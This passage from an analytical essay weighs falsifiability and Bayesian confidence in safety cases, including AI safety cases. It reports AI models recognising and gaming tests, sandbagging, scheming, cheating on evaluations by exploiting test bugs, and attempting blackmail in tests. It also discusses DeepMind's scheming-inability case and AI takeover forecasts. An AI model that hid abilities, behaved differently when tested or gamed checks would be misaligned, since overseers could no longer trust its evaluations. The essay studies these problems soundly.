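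Her other reason is that the probability of a result "if the claim is false" covers every way the claim could be false, including ways nobody has thought of. She would ask instead which errors the test could have revealed. By that measure, ten thousand clean pulls are a severe test of the claim that the interlock's failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, but not of claim (a), because an interlock that fails once in a million pulls would almost certainly have passed too. This assessment is more informative than a single posterior, which depends on the failure rate the assessor assumed.

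Colin Howson objected that severity leaves out how common true claims are. Suppose only one in 100 of a supplier's systems is safe, and one of them passes the test, which all safe systems and 2 per cent of unsafe systems pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is safe is about a third. Mayo answered that a frequency among systems is not the probability of a claim about one of them. That may be right about scientific hypotheses, but a regulator who knew the supplier's record and ignored it would approve about two unsafe systems for every safe one.

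Requiring severe tests would also exclude most claims about rare harms, such as the 787's certified venting rate, because the tests would take too long. Regulators can apply the requirement to individual steps of a safety case instead. For example, they could have asked whether the 787's nail test, which was done without the aircraft's ground wire, would have revealed a dangerous design.

### Counting the doubts removed

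Three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed basing confidence on the reasons for doubt that developers have identified and eliminated. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". The doubts can concern the claim, the evidence or the inference from one to the other. For the interlock, they might be:

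- The latch could jam open (a doubt about the claim).
- The lamp showing that the beam was on could have been faulty during the tests (a doubt about the evidence).
- Gentle pulls might not reveal wear (a doubt about the inference).

The method measures confidence by how many of the identified doubts the developers have eliminated, such as nine out of ten. It improves on the weak Bayesian standard because each doubt describes something specific that could be wrong and that someone has to check.

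The number of doubts ruled out is a poor measure of confidence. Suppose an interlock has a 10 per cent chance of containing one of ten possible faults. Nine rare faults together account for one percentage point of that chance, and the tenth accounts for the other nine. Ruling out the nine rare faults raises confidence from 90 to 90.9 per cent. Ruling out only the tenth raises it to 98.9 per cent, even though nine doubts remain. Developers can also inflate the count by listing trivial variants of the same doubt, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. They would judge a search for doubts as engineers judge a search for hazards, by the method's track record and how carefully people searched.

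Even a complete count includes only the doubts on the list. For the seL4 proof, the researchers could have eliminated every doubt they had listed and still missed the timing leaks.

### Rushby's demand for indefeasibility

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, borrowed a more demanding requirement from the theory of knowledge. In Assurance 2.0, the justification for a safety case must be indefeasible, which Bloomfield and Rushby define as meaning that "no credible new information would change the assessment". The requirement is meant to cover the unlisted doubts too, because assessors must be confident that they have overlooked nothing important.

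The standard requires only that no credible new information could overturn the safety case, so the case can still be falsifiable, as Popper wanted. An open door would refute claim (a), however good the safety case is, but assessors who have investigated thoroughly shouldn't expect to see one. The claim must be open to contrary evidence before the investigation, and by the end the investigators must have looked for all the contrary evidence they could reasonably foresee.

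The rule that the expected posterior equals the prior allows a Bayesian to put a limit on how likely an upset is. Suppose an assessor has confidence *p* in a claim and will withdraw acceptance if it falls below *t*. Whenever that happens, the claim has a probability of more than 1 − *t* of being false. But its overall probability of being false is only 1 − *p*, so such evidence cannot turn up too often:

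$$P(\text{evidence that overturns acceptance}) < \frac{1-p}{1-t}$$

If an assessor is 99.9 per cent confident and the threshold is 95 per cent, the next piece of evidence has less than a 1 in 50 chance of overturning the decision. That upper limit rises to 1 in 5 at 99 per cent confidence and to 4 in 5 at 96 per cent. An assessor who wants a decision to last therefore needs confidence well above the threshold.

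The calculation is only as reliable as her confidence, and "credible" is as vague here as it is in claim (c). Before 2011, the safety case for Fukushima's backup generators would have looked indefeasible to anyone who did not consider a large enough tsunami credible. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors accept residual doubts after showing that the risk is negligible. For example, engineers may design a spacecraft to survive two faults and then estimate the probability of three. This works only for doubts that people have thought of. Indefeasibility is a good aim for an investigation, but nobody can tell from the finished case whether the investigators achieved it.

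### A named observation, a minimum effect and a fixed threshold

Each of these requirements fixes part of the Bayesian standard. A version that excludes something would require three commitments before anyone collects evidence, with a separate set for each part of a combined claim.

The developers first have to name an observation that would count against the claim. It should be one that somebody will look for and would probably find if the claim were false, which rules out the designer's letter. Naming the observation in advance also prevents the analyst from searching through 20 subsystems for one.

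The observation must then have some minimum effect, for example by being at least ten times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. This minimum is needed even when there is a threshold for acceptance. Without it, an assessor who needs 95 per cent confidence and has 95.04 per cent would change her decision because of the yawn, so her claim would meet even the moderate version of the standard. The minimum also excludes the reworded half of the interlock claim.

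Finally, the people responsible must set the level of confidence they require to accept the claim, and the named observation must be strong enough to bring their confidence below that level. The assessor with odds of a million to one could not meet this requirement with an observation that counts ten to one against the claim. She would have to find an observation that counts much more heavily against it or defend her prior.

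The acceptance level need not be arbitrary. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the overall risk from the risk if the safety case is right, the risk if it is wrong and the probability of each:

$$R = P_{\text{right}} R_{\text{right}} + (1 - P_{\text{right}}) R_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a battery vents once in ten million hours if the safety case is right and once in 100,000 hours if it is wrong. At 99 per cent confidence in the safety case, the expected rate is about two in ten million hours, twice the certified figure. At 99.9 per cent, it is about 1.1 in ten million. A regulator who wants the expected rate to stay close to the certified one therefore needs about 99.9 per cent confidence, and would need more if a bad battery could vent more often than once in 100,000 hours.

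These commitments bring the Bayesian standard close to Popper's practice of agreeing in advance which results would count as refutations. But the named result does not have to contradict the claim. If it is observed, the developers lose permission to rely on the claim, though they can regain it with better evidence.

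## How claims that an AI model is safe fare under each standard

Developers of AI models can often name an observation that would count against a safety claim and look for it without hurting anyone. Many of their safety cases depend on an inability claim, which is a claim that a model lacks the capability needed to cause a given harm. One example is the claim that no one could get the model to break into a company's network. A tester could disprove this claim without harming a real company by getting the model to break into a copy of such a network.

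Barrett and colleagues, who applied Assurance 2.0 to AI models in 2025, contrast inability arguments with two others. One is the control argument, that the model could cause the harm but safeguards will stop it. The other is the trustworthiness argument, that the model could cause the harm but won't.

### One success and many failures

An inability claim is universal, like claim (a) about the interlock, but it covers everyone who might use the model, everything they might type and every tool they might connect to it. A single report such as "This tester got the model to do X on Tuesday with this prompt" contradicts it, but no number of failed attempts can prove it, because the next person may try something else.

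Statistics also help less than they did with the interlock. By the rule of three, 1,000 failed attempts support the claim that the success rate is below 3 in 1,000, but only for attempts like the ones the testers made. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and they can share the ones that work. If one prompt in 10,000 succeeds, 1,000 random attempts have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, while an attacker who has read about that prompt may succeed every time.

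Developers build scaffolding around models, meaning software that gives them tools and memory and organises their work into steps. A model that fails at a task in March may manage it in September with better scaffolding, even if the model itself has not changed. Its performance on a test is therefore only a lower limit on what it can do.

The wording can also protect an inability claim from refutation. Barrett and colleagues studied a template for claiming that a model would not help attackers "in any realistic setting". Unless the developers define "realistic" before the tests, they can dismiss any test in which the model does help attackers as unrealistic.

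### DeepMind's claim that a model could not scheme

Scheming means pursuing hidden aims by deception. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming even if it was misaligned, meaning that its aims conflicted with its developers' intentions. Six outside reviewers, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the case with Assurance 2.0. As they describe it, the argument was:

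- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its deployment and being able to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on a set of tests.
- Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises by modus tollens, so the reviewers questioned the premises. They argued that a model might need only one of the two abilities. For example, a model with little situational awareness might get the missing information from its instructions. DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks both abilities. Suppose an assessor treats the two as independent and is 80 per cent confident that the model lacks stealth and 80 per cent confident that it lacks situational awareness.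 She would be 96 per cent confident that it lacks at least one of them but only 64 per cent confident that it lacks both.

DeepMind required so much stealth because, it argued, ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers replied that two accidents had caused large losses without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and caused losses of more than $460 million.

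The CrowdStrike incident is a fair counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the Knight Capital incident doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The reviewers had to supply that definition because DeepMind's case didn't include one.

For the second premise, the reviewers asked how much more probable the test results were if the model lacked each ability than if it had that ability. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does badly on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the abilities in use. A model can fail a test of situational awareness because it gives up too easily or handles tools badly, and it could pass if those problems were fixed.

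The tests also overlapped. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one pattern. If each result had a likelihood ratio of 2 and all eleven were independent, together they would count 2,048 to 1 in favour of the claim. If the nine similar tests amount to one, the total is 8 to 1. (The reviewers gave no such figures, because they considered the probabilities too subjective.)

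They listed about twenty defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted about half of these. One was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test and so hides an ability. DeepMind nevertheless expected its case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

DeepMind also published no assessment of how confident it was in the main claim, or how confident it would need to be to use the model. The reviewers did not calculate a confidence figure either, because they thought it would be of little use while defeaters remained unresolved. Nobody could apply the moderate Bayesian standard to this case without a level of confidence needed for acceptance.

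| Claim in DeepMind's case | Strict standard | Bayesian standard |
|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned. | Fails until somebody defines "severe harm" | Passes the weak version if assessors roughly agree on "severe" |
| Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. | Passes once the terms have definitions | Passes the weak version; severe harm without stealth counts against it |
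| The model lacks the stealth it would need in use. | Passes once somebody defines the level needed | Passes the weak version but fails the strong one, because the tests might well miss the ability |

The review has limits too. The reviewers held the case to the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps to correct a developer's bias but can make a list of defeaters one-sided. Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of the method. But DeepMind published its argument and tests, so anyone can check the reviewers' objections against them. The reviewers praised the argument for being unusually explicit.

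### Calculating confidence in a cyber-misuse argument

In their 2025 study, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the kind of figure that was missing from DeepMind's case. They used the template's argument that a model would not create unacceptable cyber risk. Testers cannot look for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so for these the template relies on people noticing an attack and taking the model offline within seven days.

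Three claims support the seven-day limit. Monitoring detects any new kind of attack within one day, the company revises its safety case within five more, and it takes the model offline within another. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed confidence of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in these claims. They also assigned confidence to four side-claims, which justify steps in the argument, and combined all seven numbers in two ways:

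- Multiplying them gave confidence of about 0.2 in the seven-day limit.
- Adding up the doubts (one minus each confidence) and subtracting the total from one gave a negative number, which they treated as zero.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the claims are independent, and Barrett and colleagues admitted that they are not, since the same budget and staff may support all three. If one budget cut would make them fail together, multiplying makes the combined probability too low. The first three figures multiply to 0.43, but the probability that all three claims are true could be as high as 0.6.

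To be 95 per cent confident in the seven-day limit by either method, an assessor would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven parts. With 70 parts, she would need about 99.93 per cent in each. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach such levels when the claims depend on uncertain future events. They also pointed out that each added claim lowers the overall confidence, so a more thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one.

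The researchers also tried to estimate the probability that each defeater would prove justified. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates and revise them after considering one another's reasons. They used language models in place of the experts, ran the procedure ten times, and reported the average and spread. This is easier to repeat than a discussion among human experts. But agreement between runs shows only that the procedure is consistent. The estimates could still be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

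Barrett and colleagues also found a problem that better estimates would not solve. If a remaining doubt is whether monitoring would notice an unknown kind of attack in time, Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the risk of something they can't describe. This is another form of claim (c), that the list of hazards is complete. The researchers suggested arguing instead that the surrounding systems could withstand an unforeseen attack, which may be easier to test because engineers can rehearse a recovery without knowing what will cause the damage.

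### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an interlock, an AI model might behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If an unsafe model behaves well only because it recognises a test, passing that test reveals little about how it will behave in use.

Suppose a safe model passes a certain test with probability 0.98 and an unsafe one with probability 0.20. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.98 divided by 0.20, or 4.9. Now suppose the unsafe model recognises nine tests in ten and always passes those. It passes with probability

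$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.92$$

and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.98 divided by 0.92, or about 1.07. The table gives the effect on an assessor who starts 90 per cent confident that the model is safe.

| Tests the unsafe model recognises | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 97.8% | 18% |
| Nine in ten | 1.07 | 90.6% | 69% |
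| All | 0.98 | 89.8% | 100% |

The last row is extreme, but it follows from the assumptions. If an unsafe model recognises every test, it never fails one, so only safe models fail and a pass is very slight evidence that the model is unsafe. An assessor who doesn't know that the model recognises tests would treat the pass as strong evidence of safety, even though the test barely distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

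Running more tests adds evidence only slowly if an unsafe model would recognise most of them. Ten independent passes would count about 8 million to 1 in the model's favour if an unsafe model would recognise none of the tests, but only about 1.9 to 1 if it would recognise nine in ten. The tests also may not be independent, since a model that recognises one test of a certain kind may recognise all of them.

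By 2025 researchers had good evidence that models could recognise tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose. Researchers later looked for signs of this awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's report about the model, they concluded that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model had privately considered that it might be in a test.

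The notes also report that the researchers found no awareness in 83.0 per cent of individual conversation turns and unclear signs in 9.4 per cent. Clear signs of awareness appeared only in the model's internal activity in 6.5 per cent of turns, only in its output in 0.8 per cent, and in both in 0.3 per cent. Someone reading only the output would therefore have noticed about one in 23 of the turns with clear internal signs.

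Anthropic considered the 29 per cent rate low enough for it to claim, together with other evidence, a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. In the invented example, if an unsafe model recognised 29 per cent of tests and always passed those, the likelihood ratio would fall from 4.9 to about 2.3, so a pass would still be useful evidence. But the 29 per cent is an average over many tests of one model. A dangerous model might recognise tests more often, or recognise exactly the ones that would have exposed it.

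Later reports don't suggest that the problem is disappearing. Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as significant and said the model did not always put its awareness into words. That month, it also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. Researchers have also begun to use a benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), to compare models directly.

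If a model recognises a safety test, passing it is weaker evidence of safety only if that recognition changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic investigated this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. In the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, while other tests changed little. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in real use. Mowshowitz replied that the second explanation shouldn't be hard to test. He also noted that the suppression reduced the model's mentions of being tested more than its unspoken awareness, so the experiment may have underestimated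 the effect.

### One set of test runs and three results

Even a test that the model takes seriously depends on auxiliary assumptions, as the Duhem-Quine problem implies. In June 2026 the research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. For example, the model exploited bugs in the test software to find out what the hidden checks required.

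| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Suppose a developer had claimed that the model could not complete half of the tasks that take a person 50 hours. The same model behaviour supports this claim if cheating is scored as failure and falsifies it if cheating is scored as success. If cheating is left out, the interval is too wide to decide.

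Popper would have scientists agree on the scoring before the test, and METR did have a standard rule, which was to score cheating as failure. But this means assuming that the model could not have completed the task honestly. That is a cautious assumption when a developer wants to advertise a model's abilities, but not when the developer wants to show that an ability is missing. Scoring cheating as success would also be wrong, since the model never did the work. For an inability claim, it would be better to fix the bugs and run the tasks again.

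METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. In Bayesian terms, METR's judgement came mostly from its prior, and part of that prior came from the company it was assessing. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR said the review had not altered its conclusions but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

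METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected the incidents and shared them. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR said, it might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. The faults count against the claim that the model behaves well, but they support the claim that OpenAI can detect bad behaviour. Under the expected-posterior rule, if fewer faults would increase METR's concern about hidden misalignment, more faults must reduce it, and METR accepted that. A follower of Popper may still suspect that the worry is unfalsifiable, and to answer this METR would need to say what evidence could reassure it about a model with no visible faults. METR expects such reassurance to require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

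### Letting other people check the claims

Outsiders can't look for mistakes in a test if the developer keeps the test's details secret. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often publish the least detail about the claims with the greatest consequences. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require authors to list every safety claim in a paper along with the material needed to check it. Each claim would fall into one of three tiers.

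| Tier | What the authors disclose | What the claim may support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything needed to run the test again | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | The material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a summary to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

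One objection is that details of some tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, would be dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a few trusted experts can examine such material in private, as medical ethics boards do with patient records. If even that is impossible, researchers have to make a weaker claim. The reply is convincing for individual papers, but the proposal would start with a trial of at most five confidential reviews per conference and wouldn't cover the reports that developers publish themselves. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to accept the rules for the prestige of peer review.

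Publishing a test's questions can also weaken the test, because later models may train on them and recognise them. A successful repetition shows only that the original result was not a fluke or a reporting error. If a model recognised a test the first time, it will probably recognise it again and pass again. Reproducing a result therefore supports some auxiliary assumptions, but not the assumption that the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

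Evidence from outside the tests could help with that assumption. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases from the perspective of established safety engineering. It objects that these cases treat a model as safe to release because its developers could find nothing wrong with it at the end of development. Aircraft engineers argue from the decisions they made throughout design and construction, and tests are only one part of their case. The paper also criticises the cyber template for attaching evidence directly to its claim about new kinds of attack, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

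They suggest, for example, that developers could limit a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons by changing how they train it. A record of what the developers removed from the training data would be evidence of inability that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test. However, engineers know much more about why a wing holds than anyone knows about why a trained model behaves as it does. A model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. So a careful development record should raise an assessor's prior confidence less for a model than for an aircraft.

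Models also change faster than aircraft. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) applies Popper's standard to claims that language models can reason or make discoveries, and argues that many of them cannot be refuted in practice because companies keep the training data private, seldom report failed attempts and update their models continuously. After an update, even the original researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment. Updates also make it hard to refute a claim that a model is unable to do something, since the developer can respond to a successful attack by saying it worked only on last month's version.

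Vishwarupe and colleagues would require each claim to specify which version of the model the researchers tested, in what setting and with which safeguards switched on. This prevents a developer from quietly applying an old result to a new model, but it also means the evidence goes out of date with every update. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that customers who build products on a general-purpose model need a safety case for the model itself, and that developers do not currently provide one. Their example is a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI model to write code for robots that work alongside people.

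According to the reviewers, DeepMind's policy is that if a model stays below a warning level, DeepMind assumes any models it develops before the next scheduled tests will stay below the danger level. But developers are trying to improve many of the abilities being tested, since situational awareness, for example, also makes a model more useful. The reviewers therefore recommend that developers state in a safety case which observed behaviour would invalidate it. A developer would then have to withdraw the case when that behaviour appeared, even if the next scheduled tests were months away.

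## Must claims of danger pass the same test?

A developer can say in advance what behaviour would make it withdraw a safety case, but people who warn of a disaster can seldom make a similar commitment, because no amount of waiting could refute "AI will one day cause a global catastrophe". Strict falsifiability therefore favours the opposite claim, "AI will never cause a global catastrophe", even though the warning would matter more if it were true.

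For a Bayesian, evidence can count against a claim of danger as well as a claim of safety, because whatever lowers the probability of one raises the probability of the other by the same amount. But a catastrophe would reduce the probability of safety to zero, while each year without one lowers the probability of danger only slightly.

The strict standard's preference also matters little when the harm is large enough. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to report it, so nobody could ever refute the claim that AI will never kill everyone, even though the claim is logically falsifiable.

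### The charge against warnings of AI catastrophe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best-known charge that such warnings cannot be tested, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

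Barnett and colleagues object that the book's theory is about training methods that companies already use, so it ought to imply something about the models those methods have already produced. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They are asking for consequences that somebody can check before the disaster, as people living below a dam can ask of its engineers.

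They say that several such predictions are missing or have failed:

- If training gives models alien motives, people should sometimes catch models plotting to kill everyone. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that the training data never covered, and as of November 2025 they rarely if ever had.
- Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about AI for years before language models appeared, but did not predict that models this good at language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly.
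- If training shapes motives as unpredictably as the book claims, what developers train for should be a poor guide to what they get. Barnett and colleagues think it is a good guide, just as children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest usually grow up to condemn it.

They add that Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to each surprise by saying that their theory had always allowed for it. Lakatos would call such a record degenerating. However, the essay quotes no earlier forecasts, so readers can't use it to check whether the theory changed or was vague from the start.

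The third prediction depends on how training works, which is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced a species that invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, while gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every connection in a network. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that developers control those adjustments only through a simple scoring rule, which would fit easily into DNA. Researchers can investigate the question now by training models towards a chosen motive and seeing how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

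### What counts as an early prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares do claim support from existing models. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list six kinds of misbehaviour. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots fed some users' delusions. They write that these cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts", and contrast that theory with the view that AIs are easy to make nice.

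Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is human behaviour, and that the chatbot Grok was imitating a real person when it called itself "MechaHitler". The two sides are comparing the theory of alien drives with different rivals. Suppose such incidents have a probability of 0.9 if models have alien drives, 0.9 if they have human drives, and 0.2 if niceness is easy to train. The incidents then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 4.5 to 1, but they don't help decide between alien and human drives.

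*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply by S.K., offers a better candidate for an alien drive, an obsession with spirals that several models have shown and nobody can easily explain. S.K. also argues that human drives would be little comfort, since ordinary humans have committed genocide. That is a fair point about the danger, but relying on it means giving up the book's more specific theory that the drives would be alien. To make that theory testable, its defenders need to say beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as merely human.

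Credit for a prediction also depends on what people already knew. Another reader on the forum recalled a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose controller was rewarded for riding towards a goal and not penalized for riding away, so it rode in circles. A Lego robot from 2004, rewarded for staying on a track, drove back and forth along one straight section. Anyone who later predicted that AI systems would exploit badly chosen rewards was right, but the prediction was not novel by Lakatos's definition.

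Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as much weaker evidence than misbehaviour. A model's assurance that it is friendly is "just not very much evidence", they write, because its developers repeatedly trained it to say so. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the idea is implausible.

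Bayes' rule supports Yudkowsky and Soares about a model's assurances that it is friendly. If training would make a model call itself friendly whatever its motives, the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The cookie comparison is also poor, because any colleague who bakes already has the power to poison the office, so a long record of harmless cookies shows that people who could have done harm didn't. S.K. points out that no existing model could take over or survive without humans, so the fact that none has tried is little evidence of what a more capable model would do.

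But the discount can't apply to everything a model does. If misbehaviour raises confidence in the theory that models have alien drives, the expected-posterior rule requires the absence of misbehaviour to lower that confidence. Suppose a new generation of models has a 90 per cent chance of at least one serious incident if the theory is true, and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. An incident would then favour the theory by only 1.8 to 1, while a generation with no serious incidents would count against it by 5 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer much of the charge by publishing figures like these before each new generation of models.

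### The opposite forecast

An untestable warning may still be true, as Popper's account allows. One of the forum's readers argues that if some dangerous behaviour cannot appear until systems are very capable, it is silly to answer a logical argument for it by saying that there is no empirical evidence. Such an argument can be valid without empirical evidence, but its conclusion still depends on its premises, and premises about what training does to a network are empirical.

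People who forecast that AI will turn out well must also say what evidence would count against their forecast. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs are strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but too weak to take over. They compare such an AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but could not conquer the world. They say developers will find and correct faults during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They name no observation in their essay that would make them give up this forecast.

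Greater obedience in weak models is not enough to support the optimistic forecast, because pessimists expect that too. S.K. cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company develops a series of increasingly capable AIs until researchers can no longer read a model's reasoning and so fail to notice that it is misaligned. If two forecasts agree on everything until it is too late to act, no evidence obtainable in time favours either, and it is unfair to call only one unfalsifiable. Each side is then left with its prior. This is a bigger problem for people with more confident views, so it counts more against someone who says "everyone dies" than against someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent.

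The forecasts do differ about repairs. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the probable causes and build a spacecraft that worked. AI companies, they argue, retrain a model until a fault becomes rare, without learning what caused it. They note that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users, was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases. Barnett and colleagues regard the same patching as proof that iteration works. Researchers could compare the two views by recording how often a patched fault returns in situations the patch did not cover.

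### Updating on quiet years

As with the prediction about Herley's password, years without a catastrophe count most against a forecast that expected one soon. If a forecaster expects a constant yearly risk and an average wait of *m* years, then after *t* quiet years

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times e^{-t/m}$$

Suppose two forecasters are both 50 per cent confident of disaster, but one expects to wait five years for it on average and the other fifty. After five years without a disaster, the first should be 27 per cent confident and the second 48 per cent. After ten years, the first should be 12 per cent confident and the second 45 per cent.

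If the risk is constant, the average remaining wait never changes, so the first forecaster can honestly say every year that the disaster, if it is coming, is about five years away. She cheats only if she repeats that estimate without becoming less confident that the disaster is coming.

Some dangers would also give early signs. Suppose an assessor considers three hypotheses, and each year is quiet, brings an alarming incident (such as an AI system in use resisting shutdown), or brings a catastrophe. All the numbers are invented.

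| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a quiet year | Chance of an incident | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 80% | 95% | 5% | None |
| Danger with early signs | 10% | 70% | 30% | None before the first incident |
| Danger without early signs | 10% | 93% | 5% | 2% |

Bayes' rule then gives her confidence after each record.

| Record | No danger | Danger with early signs | Danger without early signs |
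|---|---|---|---|
| 5 quiet years | 87.8% | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| 10 quiet years | 90.3% | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| 20 quiet years | 92.4% | 0.03% | 7.5% |
| An incident in the first year | 53.3% | 40.0% | 6.7% |

Ten quiet years nearly rule out the danger that gives early signs but barely lower the probability of the one that gives none, which then makes up about 94 per cent of the remaining risk. The assessor gave this untestable version 10 per cent at the start, so she is not retreating to it to escape the evidence. If she had put the whole 20 per cent on a danger with early signs, ten quiet years would have lowered her estimate to 1.2 per cent. Claiming then that the danger gives no signs, and returning to 20 per cent, would be the kind of excuse Lakatos condemned.

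An incident in the first year raises the total risk from 20 to 47 per cent but lowers the probability of a danger that gives no warning signs. So alarming incidents can't all count as evidence for a theory that predicts none. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to making this mistake when they cite misbehaviour as evidence and also write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Their position is consistent if weak models behave strangely in unusual cases but a superintelligence would attack without warning. But then the strange behaviour supports their account of training, and their claim about superintelligence needs separate support.

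The danger must also have been able to appear in those years. The book's title is a conditional, so years in which nobody has built a superintelligence do not test it, just as years without a flood do not test a flood wall. Those years count only against forecasts of when somebody will build a superintelligence.

Years without a catastrophe can be evidence against a claimed risk of extinction, despite the objection that nobody would survive to observe an extinction. Similarly, a man who survives ten rounds of Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder each time, should suspect that the gun is empty, even though he would not have lived to observe another outcome. With one bullet in six chambers, he would have had an 84 per cent chance of dying.

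### Inductive risk and the burden of proof

The probability of a danger is a separate question from how much evidence people need before acting on it. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the book's evidence is too weak to guide public policy. S.K. replies that a superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide and an 80 per cent chance of creating a utopia would still be a bad idea. Someone could accept that 20 per cent figure and still agree with Barnett and colleagues that nobody has shown AI will kill everyone.

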